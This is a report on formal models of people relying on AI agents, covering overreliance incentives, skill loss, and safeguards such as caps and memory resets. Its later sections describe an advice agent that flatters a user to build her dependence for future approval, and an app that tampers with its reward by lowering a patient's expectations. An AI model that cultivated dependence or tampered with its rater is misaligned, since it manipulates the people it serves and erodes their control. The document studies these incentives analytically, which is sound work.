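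This scheme moves the distant reward into the present, but the session still feels like −1. If it works, it shows that she responds to points, whereas the burden models require the session itself to feel less burdensome. To test whether badges do more than add a reward, an experimenter could find the smallest payment for which the patient will do one session, before the badges start and again after they end. If she wanted $5 before and wants $3 afterwards, with her strength and the value of recovery to her unchanged, the session now feels less burdensome.

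## What happens to effort and skill when the agent does the work

An agent can make an exercise feel lighter while the principal still does it, or it can do the work itself. If a motorised brace lifts the patient's arm, her effort cost falls to zero, but her muscles do no work, so her shoulder stays weak.

Whether the principal should let the agent take over depends on what she wants from the work. If she only wants a tax form filed, it makes little difference who fills it in, but she can gain strength or knowledge only through her own effort. Many jobs produce both a result and skill, as when a day of programming produces code and makes the programmer slightly better. When an agent takes over such a job, it also changes the principal's later decisions, because without practice she makes more mistakes and needs more effort to avoid them.

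### Accepting advice that is worse than her own judgement

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a principal can have good reason to follow advice that she knows is worse than her own judgement. Suppose a correct decision is worth r to her and a wrong one costs her f. The agent is right with probability p_A, and she is right with probability p_P if she works out the answer herself, which has an effort cost of b. Her options are worth

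- accepting the advice: p_A r − (1 − p_A) f
- solving the problem: p_P r − (1 − p_P) f − b

She therefore accepts when

p_A ≥ p_P − b/(r + f).

If r = f = 1 and b = 0.3, the last term is 0.15. Suppose the principal would be right 85% of the time and the agent 75%. Solving the problem herself is then worth 0.40, and accepting the agent's answer is worth 0.50. Over 100 decisions, accepting leads to ten more mistakes, which lower her payoff by 20, but saves her effort worth 30.

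Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and stress that it can occur without irrationality or ignorance. Telling her more about the agent's accuracy would not help, because she already knows it. But if she alone bears the consequences, she has chosen well by her own standards. The term fits better when the mistakes harm someone else, as when a tired doctor accepts a wrong reading of a patient's scan.

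Impatience widens the gap. If the consequences arrive one step after the effort, γ_P multiplies r + f. At γ_P = 0.5 the last term doubles to 0.30, and she accepts advice that is right only 55% of the time.

The proposed remedy is a bonus for correct answers that she works out herself. A bonus of b/p_P, here about 0.35, cancels the effort cost on average, so she accepts only when the agent is at least as accurate as she is. To set the bonus, an employer has to know how hard the task feels to her and how often she is right, and both are difficult to observe.

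Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the agent's suggestion and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The last group earned 3p, plus 6p for solving images on which the agent was unsure.

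| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the agent was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images that people usually judge better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted advice outright, but some answers counted as independent were copied from the agent. Some participants wrote that they had chosen to solve an image and then entered the agent's suggestion to collect the bonus. The rate of "independent" answers that matched the suggestion was 17% without a bonus, 45% with a bonus on every image and 32% with the targeted bonus, though some of those people will have reached the same answer by themselves.

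The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weak. The paper reports the one-point gain in accuracy as highly significant (t = 5.04), but the effect size is only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally give a t of about 0.5 for two groups of 60 people. The paper's weighting of participants seems to have made the result look far more certain than it is. The targeted bonus also increased mental load and slowed people down. Based on the averages in the table, people with the targeted bonus got about 15.4 images right in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 for those without a bonus.

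### Paying for vigilance as the agent improves

Employers often pay for accuracy instead. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes ever more expensive as the agent gets better. They call the employer the principal, but in this report the principal is still the person working with the agent.

In their model, the agent makes an error with probability p, and the principal catches it with a probability that depends on her effort e. If she simply submits the agent's output, she is right with probability 1 − p. Suppose that she catches errors with probability e, that effort costs her e²/2, and that the employer pays R for each correct output. A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = Rp. To keep her effort at 0.8, the employer has to pay

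- 8 per correct output if the agent errs on 10% of tasks
- 80 if it errs on 1%
- 800 if it errs on 0.1%

Almost all of this money rewards her for the agent's accuracy. Paying only above a certain score, checking a random sample or comparing her answers with other people's may cost less, but Yin and colleagues prove that the amount needed still grows without limit if payment depends only on which outputs are correct. For someone who values money linearly, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p).

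The model doesn't allow fines, and allowing them would change the result. A fine of 800 for each missed error would also keep her effort at 0.8 when the agent errs on 0.1% of tasks, and she would lose only 0.16 per task on average. But few people would take a job in which one missed error could cost them 800.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. On a small share of tasks, the employer makes the agent give a wrong answer and pays the principal a bonus for correcting it. With planted errors on 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, the principal again chooses an effort of 0.8, because 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.64 per task, however accurate the agent becomes.

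This works only if she can't recognise the planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the agent has made. In simulations with survey and protein data, their full method, which also chooses which items people should label, cost roughly 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. The simulated workers responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings with real workers could be quite different.

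High vigilance may also not be worthwhile. When the agent errs on 0.1% of tasks, a principal who exerts an effort of 0.8 bears an effort cost of 0.32 per task and catches eight errors in 10,000 tasks. That effort is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed error exceeds 400.

### When skill depends on effort

So far, the principal's own accuracy, p_P, has stayed fixed. If she stops practising and it falls from 85% to 70%, advice that is right 75% of the time becomes better than her own judgement. By the standard of accuracy, she no longer relies on the advice too much, but only because relying on it has made her own judgement worse.

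Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, work out when this process lowers long-run output. In the simplest version of their model, the principal's skill s, her effort e and the agent's assistance a add up to a total input. Output rises with the input, but at a diminishing rate, and each unit of effort has the same cost. She therefore adds effort until the total input reaches x*, the point at which another unit would produce less than it costs. Her effort is x* − s − a, or zero if skill and assistance already exceed x*.

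If the principal's skill is fixed, better assistance never lowers output. At first, each extra unit of assistance replaces a unit of her effort, so output stays the same. Once she makes no effort, further assistance raises output.

Aouad and colleagues then let skill change. The principal moves up a skill level at a rate that increases with her effort, and drops a level at a constant rate. Long-run output is the average of her output at each skill level, weighted by the time she spends there.

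Suppose skill s has two levels, 0 for an unskilled principal and 20 for a skilled one. Each month, an unskilled principal becomes skilled with probability 0.001 + 0.01e, and a skilled one loses her skill with probability 0.1. The first 10 units of input each produce 1 unit of output, and any further units produce 0.5 each. Effort costs 0.8 a unit, so x* is 10.

| Assistance | Effort when unskilled | Share of time skilled | Long-run output |
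|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 42% | 12.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 29% | 12.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 17% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 10.1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1% | 12.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 1% | 15.1 |

As assistance rises from 0 to 10, the principal still produces 10 when unskilled, and her output when skilled rises from 15 to 20. Her average output falls, however, because she is now rarely skilled. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. If she had stayed skilled half the time, assistance of 10 would have raised her average output to 15.0. Average output returns to its earlier peak only when the agent can produce that much almost alone.

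The decline occurs when more assistance reduces learning by a larger percentage than it increases the value of being skilled. When assistance rises from level 8 to level 9, the monthly chance of becoming skilled falls from 2.1% to 1.1%, while the output advantage of a skilled principal rises only from 9 to 9.5. Skill must also fade quickly enough, because a principal whose skill hardly fades ends up skilled almost all the time anyway. If learning doesn't depend on effort, better assistance never lowers output. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the decline more with new or advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, than with basic ones.

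The principal in this model considers only today's payoff. The researchers report that a decline can also occur when she looks ahead, and that a weaker decline can occur when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

An unreliable agent can lower output even if skill is fixed. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, doing it takes effort worth 0.4, and the agent can do the whole task when it works. The principal must decide how much to do before she knows whether the agent will fail. If it works half the time, she does the task herself, because that gives her a payoff of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the task always gets done. If the agent improves and works 70% of the time, she leaves the task to it, and the task gets done only 70% of the time. Her payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but anyone else who depends on the output is worse off. The drop in output disappears if she can see that the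 agent has failed and step in.

### Measured losses

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that people performed worse without the agent after using it. But most of them measured people's failure to learn, not the loss of skills they already had.

In the largest of these studies, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with or without a GPT-4 tutor. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with the basic tutor did 48% better on practice problems and 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version with more guidance and restrictions largely avoided this harm.

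Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with 52 software developers who were learning something new. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (d = 0.74) and were not significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. Those who asked it conceptual questions retained more of what they learned, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been more interested or able to begin with.

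Help may also make people less willing to try. In a reading experiment with 168 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who had used AI with a control group that had not, on three final problems without it. The AI group solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for the control group, and also skipped more. The skipping could mean that the same effort had come to feel harder, which would be the opposite of the burden relief in the chain model. It could also mean that people expected to fail or resented losing the help.

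In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solving logic puzzles could choose whether to ask an AI for help. When they later worked without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This comparison is weak evidence about the AI's effect, because people who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask for help.

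The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI for other procedures with the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill in this way. According to the review, the doctors were not randomised, and different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the drop.

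Some studies, however, found no loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a 968-participant trial in which people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. In this trial the principal did the work and the agent checked it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites a 2024 study that found no later loss of skill, and cautions that the randomised experiments do not establish a lasting loss. A test soon after the help ends can't distinguish a lost skill from one that would return after a week of practice.

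### Why people may not go back

How quickly a lost skill returns also affects whether a group can stop relying on an agent. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), people work either alone or with an agent. Someone working alone earns an amount equal to their current skill, which climbs towards 1 with practice. Someone working with the agent earns a fixed amount v, and their skill decays towards 0. From time to time, people compare their earnings with someone else's and tend to copy whoever earns more.

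A group of experts takes up the agent only if v is above 1, that is, if it pays better than expert work. Without skill loss, they would also drop it as soon as v fell below 1. With skill loss, the first person to go back starts with no skill and earns almost nothing, so nobody copies her, and she may give up before she has relearned enough. If people respond only weakly to differences in earnings, the group goes back only when v is below

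ρ/(1 + ρ),

where ρ measures how quickly people relearn relative to how often they switch. With ρ = 0.4 this is 0.29, or 0.32 with the stronger imitation that Lambiotte mainly uses. If v is 0.6, a group that already depends on the agent keeps using it, although everyone in it would earn more as an expert.

The speed at which skills fade doesn't affect this threshold, but it does determine how easily the group becomes dependent in the first place. In one simulation, v rose from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and then returned to 0.6. Every simulated group went back to working alone after 15 time units of high v, but none did after 17. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, 17 time units is around four months. When skills faded four times as fast, about 11 weeks of high v was enough to prevent a return.

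It also matters who has the remaining skill. In Lambiotte's main example, skill held by someone who still works alone did about three times as much to bring a group back to working without the agent as the same amount held by an agent user, because the user's skill keeps fading until she returns to working alone.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and the people in it copy others without looking ahead. A principal who did look ahead could reverse her dependence by herself if she were patient enough. With v = 0.6 and skills that take about five weeks to adapt, relearning is worth the lost earnings if her weekly discount factor γ_P is above about 0.88. Making her more patient could therefore reverse her dependence, and so could training that helps her relearn faster. Lambiotte expects such training to make it easier for a whole group to reverse its dependence.

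### When a skill is not worth keeping

The principal can still gain from letting the agent do the work, because output doesn't account for the effort she saves. Aouad and colleagues interpret the constant cost of effort as the value of her time elsewhere. A programmer who no longer has to remember syntax, for example, might spend that time learning to design better systems. In the two-level example, subtracting a cost of 0.8 per unit of effort from output gives an average payoff of 8.5 with no assistance, 10.2 with assistance of 8 and 10.1 with assistance of 10. With assistance of 10, the principal loses her skill and produces less than she did without the agent, but she is better off than she was then and only slightly worse off than she would be with the weaker agent.

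In *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a firm decides how much to involve a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving her lowers output today but builds skill that the firm will need when the AI fails.

Suppose the agent completes 90% of a day's work when it functions. The principal completes 60% alone if she practises one day in ten, and 20% if she never practises. She then loses 30% of a day's work on each practice day, and her practice saves 40% on each day the agent fails. Practising is worthwhile if the agent fails on more than about 7% of days. This threshold would be much lower if failures came at the worst moments, as they might for a doctor or a pilot.

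A more reliable agent does not always weaken the case for having workers practise. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn most alongside a system that usually works but sometimes fails, so a firm may involve them most when reliability is intermediate. Which workers get to practise can also depend on the job market. A firm whose workers can't leave involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change jobs, the firm may favour the more skilled, who look for jobs that will make their skills more valuable.

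An agent can also teach while it helps, if its designers make it patient enough. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chooses which test results a doctor sees. In one example, she badly overestimates the importance of the most informative of three tests. If the algorithm leaves that test out, her average squared error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. If it shows her all three, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that, because in this example she learns from a single use.

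Teaching the doctor gives the lower total error from the third patient onwards. With discounting, the algorithm teaches her if γ_A is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that the algorithm chooses more informative tests when it discounts the future less or when the doctor learns more efficiently. They add that in an emergency it may be better to rely on what she already understands, because errors she makes while learning would harm the current patient.

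## When the agent gains by making the principal rely on it

In the model by Noti and colleagues, a more patient algorithm teaches more, because it gains when the doctor makes fewer errors. A patient agent that gains from the principal's approval may instead give up some approval now so that she relies on it later.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an agent that can only give advice. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building such systems because they affect the world only when someone follows their answers. But a driver whose app usually gives good directions may stop checking them, and a year later she may be unable to find the route herself, even though she could have ignored the app on any trip.

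### Reliance as a state

Reliance, written ε, is the share of the principal's behaviour that follows the agent's advice. In each round she does what the agent recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Each message m also changes her reliance in the next round:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(m)(1 − ε(t)).

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η(m) is how strongly the message builds reliance. η is 0 for a plain answer and higher for a flattering message that encourages dependence. The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow.

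Suppose the patient with the injured shoulder starts with no reliance on her app, δ is 0.05, and the app sends only messages with η = 0.1. Her reliance is then

- after one round: 0.95 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.100
- after two rounds: 0.95 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0.900 = 0.185
- after three rounds: 0.95 × 0.185 + 0.1 × 0.815 = 0.257

Her reliance reaches 0.371 after five rounds and levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds. If the app switches to plain answers after the fifth round, her reliance falls only to 0.287 over the next five.

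A message can build reliance no matter what it recommends. The app could flatter her while telling her to do the exercises she had already planned. A reviewer who looked only for advice that changes her behaviour would find nothing wrong with that message.

### Building reliance as an investment

The agent's reward in each round is the principal's approval. A plain answer gets the most approval for its content. A cultivating message builds reliance but is slightly less useful, so it gets c less. Existing reliance adds αε to the reward, because a principal who already defers to the agent questions the same answer less and rates it higher.

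A cultivating message therefore costs c today and raises tomorrow's reliance by η(1 − ε). The extra reliance earns α per unit tomorrow, α(1 − δ) the day after, and so on. With the agent's discount factor γ_A, the message pays for itself if

γ_A αη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ_A(1 − δ)) > c.

The left-hand side is largest when the principal doesn't yet rely on the agent at all. Setting ε = 0 and solving for γ_A gives the lowest patience at which cultivation can pay:

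γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Solving for ε instead gives the level of reliance at which one more message no longer pays:

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ_A(1 − δ)) / (αηγ_A).

Oberman's main theorem has three parts:

- If γ_A is at or below γ*, the agent does best by always answering plainly, and any existing reliance fades at rate δ.
- If γ_A is above γ* and reliance doesn't fade, the agent does best by cultivating in every round until reliance reaches ε̂, then answering plainly forever. As γ_A approaches 1, so does ε̂.
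- Whether or not reliance fades, plain answers are best once reliance is at or above ε̂.

With c = η = 0.1, α = 1 and no fading, γ* is 0.5. An agent with γ_A = 0.45 always answers plainly. An agent with γ_A = 0.55 sends two cultivating messages, which bring reliance to 0.19, and then stops. An agent with γ_A = 0.9 keeps sending them until reliance is at least 0.89.

The agent cultivates first and stops later because, without fading, each cultivating message adds the same amount of reliance whenever it is sent, and an earlier message has more rounds in which to benefit the agent. If reliance fades, the agent may have to keep replenishing it. In Oberman's calculations with δ = 0.05 and γ_A = 0.9, the agent cultivates forever, because it would stop only if reliance rose above 0.74, and reliance never exceeds two-thirds. If fading is so fast that δ is at least αη/c, then γ* is 1 or more, and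 cultivation isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Now suppose that cultivation works ten times more slowly, with η = 0.01, and that reliance doesn't fade within a session but returns to zero at the end. The threshold γ* is now about 0.909, so an agent with γ_A = 0.95 would cultivate if the session never ended. In a short session, the best time to cultivate is the first round. The message costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round, which is worth

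- in a 15-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097
- in a 16-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.102

So cultivation never pays in fifteen rounds, and it does in sixteen. The change at sixteen is tiny, though. The agent gains 0.002 from its first cultivating message and would lose by sending a second, so reliance reaches only 1%. The same calculation for longer sessions gives:

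| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| no limit | 64 | 47% |

Oberman chose these parameters for illustration, and the safe session length is sensitive to them. If a cultivating message cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, the longest safe session would be six rounds. If it still cost 0.1 but built reliance at η = 0.1, the longest would be two rounds. If reliance faded by 5% a round, this agent would never cultivate, even in a session of unlimited length.

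### What the principal can still guarantee

Oberman measures the principal's power by the value she can guarantee whatever the agent says. She chooses a policy that doesn't depend on the messages, the agent then chooses the messages that are worst for her, and her guaranteed value is the most she can secure under these conditions:

W(x, ε) = max over her policies of the min over the agent's messages of her value.

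Here x is her situation, such as the state of her shoulder. The calculation keeps reliance fixed at its current level.

Suppose a day with exercise is worth 1 to the patient and a day without it is worth 0, and that she would exercise every day if she had no app. If the app always recommends rest, she exercises only on the days when she doesn't follow it. Her guaranteed value is therefore 1 − ε a day, where ε is her reliance, the share of days on which she follows the app. At a reliance of 47%, her guaranteed value falls to 0.53 a day, even though she wants recovery as much as before and can still do the exercises.

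More generally, guaranteed value can't rise with reliance if the agent can recommend anything the principal might do herself. An agent that directs 50% of her behaviour can copy one that directs 20% by recommending what she was about to do anyway three-fifths of the time and giving the other agent's advice the rest of the time. The worst it can do is therefore at least as bad as the worst the other agent can do. Guaranteed value can rise if the agent's recommendations are more limited. For example, if an app could recommend only exercises better than the ones she would choose, her guaranteed value would rise as she relied on it more.

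By this measure, even a kind agent reduces her power. If the app always tells her to exercise, she exercises every day, but her guarantee is still 1 − ε, because she couldn't resist if the advice changed. Oberman takes this idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The paper also has a broader index of loss, which is the lost guarantee plus the damage already done, minus a credit for good advice, and the kind app scores zero on it.

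### A check, a cap and a reset

Oberman compares three safeguards. One is a one-time check, in which a designer measures reliance at launch. Low reliance at launch doesn't show that later messages will do little harm, because reliance can rise from zero to 47%, as in the table. A message can redirect at most a share ε of the principal's behaviour, but this limit holds at every level of reliance, so the check rules nothing out. Oberman proves that starting reliance alone can't limit the eventual loss, because a sufficiently patient agent can bring reliance as close to 1 as we like. The designer could predict the final level with the formula for ε̂, but only by also measuring γ_A, α, η and c.

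A cap keeps reliance from ever exceeding a fixed level. An app that gave advice on only one day in ten would have a cap of 10%, since the patient could follow its advice on no more days than that. Oberman proves that under a cap of ε̄ the principal's guaranteed value falls by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². The paper uses one discount factor for both parties, but the principal's, γ_P, is the one that matters here. With γ_P = 0.9 and a cap of 5%, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10, which is a weak guarantee. The loss in the exercise example is only 0.5, but the general bound is higher because a single piece of bad advice can do lasting damage.

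Suppose the app always recommends a movement that would permanently injure the patient, and she follows it 5% of the time. After 50 rounds, she has a 92% chance of having been injured. The cap limits the app's influence over what she does next, but it doesn't undo an injury. The app still has an incentive to cultivate below the cap, unless the cap is too low to allow even one cultivating message.

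A memory reset returns reliance to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If that level is zero and the sessions are short enough, as in the fifteen-round example, an agent that maximises approval has no reason to cultivate reliance. But the reset doesn't limit cultivation within a session. At η = 0.1, an agent that cultivates reliance for some other reason could bring it to 77% by the fifteenth round. The reset also doesn't undo past damage.

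It is also unclear how a designer would reset reliance, because deleting the app's record of past conversations doesn't remove the patient's habit of following its advice. If the habit persists, a reset helps only to the extent that the agent's reward excludes later sessions. A cap also limits good advice along with bad, and a reset makes the app less useful by deleting its record of the patient's progress.

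### Do people's reliance and approval behave like this?

The agent has a reason to cultivate only if reliance raises approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated system to classify conversations with the AI model Claude, including more than 500,000 that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. But ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted on such a judgement or decision, often with signs of regret. So α may be positive until the principal notices what has happened, and negative afterwards.

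These ratings don't establish that deference causes approval. People who defer may be more generous raters, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite deference, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies had little effect on the share of replies that encouraged deference. That is mildly reassuring about single replies, but the test didn't measure whether an agent gains by building reliance over many rounds.

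The cost c may also be zero or negative, because people often enjoy flattery immediately. Then γ* is zero or below, so even an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to avoid flattery, and shortening the session doesn't help.

Another assumption is that reliance depends on the agent's efforts to cultivate it, not on the quality of its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. When an adviser that was always right disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For an adviser that was always wrong, the figure fell from 56% to 35%.

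Without feedback, people did not learn to tell good advisers from bad ones. The paper reports that they adopted a consistently wrong adviser's answers 48% of the time and a consistently right adviser's answers 38% of the time. Oberman's assumption therefore seems more reasonable where people rarely find out whether advice was good. Flattery was the strategy most associated with success, but the researchers did not vary it experimentally. Success in one conversation also does not necessarily mean greater reliance in the next.

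The starting figures are high, so if adopting an answer in a quiz is a fair guide to reliance, people may begin well above the 47% at which the agent in the example stops cultivating reliance. The agent would then have no reason to cultivate more, but the principal's guaranteed value would be low from the start.

Good advice can build reliance too. An informal forum post, *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, argues that successful delegation encourages more delegation, and puts the probability at about 80%. The driver in Oberman's example stops checking the directions because they are usually right. But the formal model sets η = 0 for plain answers, so it doesn't cover this case. If plain answers also build reliance, the first part of the theorem fails, because reliance can grow even when the agent never cultivates it.

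### Following, ignoring or thinking about advice

In Oberman's model, the principal either follows advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a plan of her own. A driver would be doing that if she inferred from a suggested turn that there was traffic ahead and then picked her own route. Oberman shows that a principal who can also use messages this way is guaranteed at least as much value, so the limits on her loss still hold. Whether her guaranteed value falls steadily as reliance rises is an open question.

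That result assumes she makes the best possible use of what she reads. Real people can reason their way to a wrong answer with an agent's help. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Knowing the adviser's motives may not help much. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot that promoted the worse of two virtual funds reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

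People can also check advice before following it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes this option, which takes time and effort, and lets people learn from results and from their peers whom to trust. If the patient checked half the advice she would otherwise follow, and always caught bad advice when she checked, her guaranteed value at a reliance of 47% would rise from 0.53 to 0.76, before subtracting the time and effort spent checking.

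Oberman also assumes that the principal's wants and unassisted skill stay the same. If she loses skill from lack of practice, her guaranteed value falls at every level of reliance, and neither a cap nor a reset restores it. If her wants change, it is no longer obvious which wants should define her guarantee, and Oberman leaves that problem to future work.

### Habit as a stock

The principal in this model doesn't foresee that following advice today will make her follow more of it tomorrow. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, make the opposite assumption. They treat a habit as a stock of "consumption capital", S, which grows with use and depreciates at a rate δ. In its simplest form,

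rate of change of S = consumption − δS.

A person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. She knows this and considers the future harm when deciding how much to consume today. Critics object that many addicts are ambivalent and want help restraining themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they freely planned their consumption.

Oberman points out that patience has opposite effects in the two models. Becker and Murphy find that people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions, because the later harm deters them less. In Oberman's model the agent does the planning, and it cultivates if it is patient. Depreciation also has opposite effects. When a habit fades quickly, a harmful good does the consumer less harm in the long run, but the agent profits less from cultivating the habit.

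The two models also differ in how a habit ends. Under constant cultivation, Oberman's principal reaches the same level of reliance wherever she starts. The consumer in the older model can have a tipping point, below which consumption falls to zero and above which it keeps growing. If reliance has a tipping point, a single reset that takes the principal below it could end the habit, whereas in Oberman's model the agent could build her reliance up again.

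Combining the two ideas shows how the principal's own patience could protect her. Suppose the patient can choose whether to open a flattering message. Opening it is worth 0.1 to her today and permanently raises her reliance by 0.01, which costs her 0.01 on every later day because the app recommends rest. She does better to leave it unopened if

0.01 × γ_P/(1 − γ_P) > 0.1,

or γ_P above about 0.909. The agent's threshold in the earlier example is also 0.909, because both calculations use the same numbers. The message therefore appeals to both of them only if the agent is more patient than this and the principal less. An agent that could also change γ_P would have a reason to keep it low.

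## Reward tampering through the person who gives the reward

The agent in Oberman's model earns more approval by making the principal rely on it. An agent with the same reward could also do so by changing what she approves of. Suppose the patient rates her app every week and the rating is the app's reward. The app can earn a better rating by helping her shoulder recover, or by persuading her to expect less.

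Persuading her to expect less is reward tampering, which means gaining reward by improperly influencing the process that produces it, including the person who gives feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering from gaming, where the agent exploits a badly written reward without interfering with the process that produces it. The viewing app that made the patient impatient so that she would watch videos was gaming its reward. Its designers had chosen to reward viewing, and her impatience helped the app earn that reward but played no part in calculating it.

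*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms more loosely, calling both kinds of behaviour reward hacking and treating tampering as one form of it.

### The reward function and its inputs

A reward function is a rule that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering by whether the agent interferes with the rule or the information.

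An agent can interfere with the rule that determines its reward by altering the program that computes it, or by influencing the feedback designers use to train that program. In experiments, for example, rats that could stimulate their own brains' pleasure centre through an electrode did so until they forgot to eat. An agent can also leave the rule intact and interfere with the information the rule uses. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault that makes its GPS receiver register that the car has arrived, and stop driving.

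A principal can be in either part of this scheme:

- If her rating is the reward, she is the reward function, and an agent that changes her standards has changed the rule.
- If designers train a reward function on her ratings, an agent that changes her standards has tampered with the feedback.
- If the agent shows her a flattering graph of her progress, her standards stay the same, and the agent has tampered with the inputs.

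Changing a person's discount factor or effort cost is reward tampering only if it affects the reward through her ratings. The app designed by Nofshin and colleagues earns its reward when she recovers, so raising her discount factor, γ_P, is not reward tampering, however much it changes her.

The definition also depends on what counts as improper influence. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have certain conditions in mind, such as the agent not meddling with the feedback, and define tampering as breaking those conditions. An ordinary MDP doesn't include them, so tampering can't be identified from the MDP alone. A physiotherapist who corrects a patient's unrealistic hopes changes the standard by which the patient will judge the treatment, but few people would object.

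### One graph and a test

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities that shows which variables an agent could gain by controlling. An arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. The app's diagram needs four variables: its message (a decision), the patient's standard and her progress (chance events), and her rating (the utility). The arrows are:

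- message → standard
- message → progress
- standard → progress, because what she expects affects how hard she works
- standard → rating
- progress → rating

Suppose that her standard is the progress she thinks she should have made, and that her rating is 5 + progress − standard. The app has four options:

| App's message | Her standard afterwards | Her progress | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | 3 |
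| coach her | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| lower her expectations | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| frighten her about her shoulder | 8 | 6 | 3 |

An app that maximises her rating lowers her expectations, although she makes less progress than she would have made without the app.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive to capture the idea that an agent gains by controlling a variable. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would be different if the variable took the value it would have under some other action. The app's best message earns a rating of 6. If her standard had stayed at 4, as it does when the app coaches her, the same message would have left her progress at 2 and earned a rating of 3. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her standard.

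A graph allows a control incentive over a variable if a path along the arrows leads from the agent's decision through that variable to the utility. The app's graph has two such paths through her standard, one that continues directly to the rating and one that goes through her progress. Without the arrow from the message to her standard, neither path would exist, so the app could have no control incentive over her standard, whatever the numbers were.

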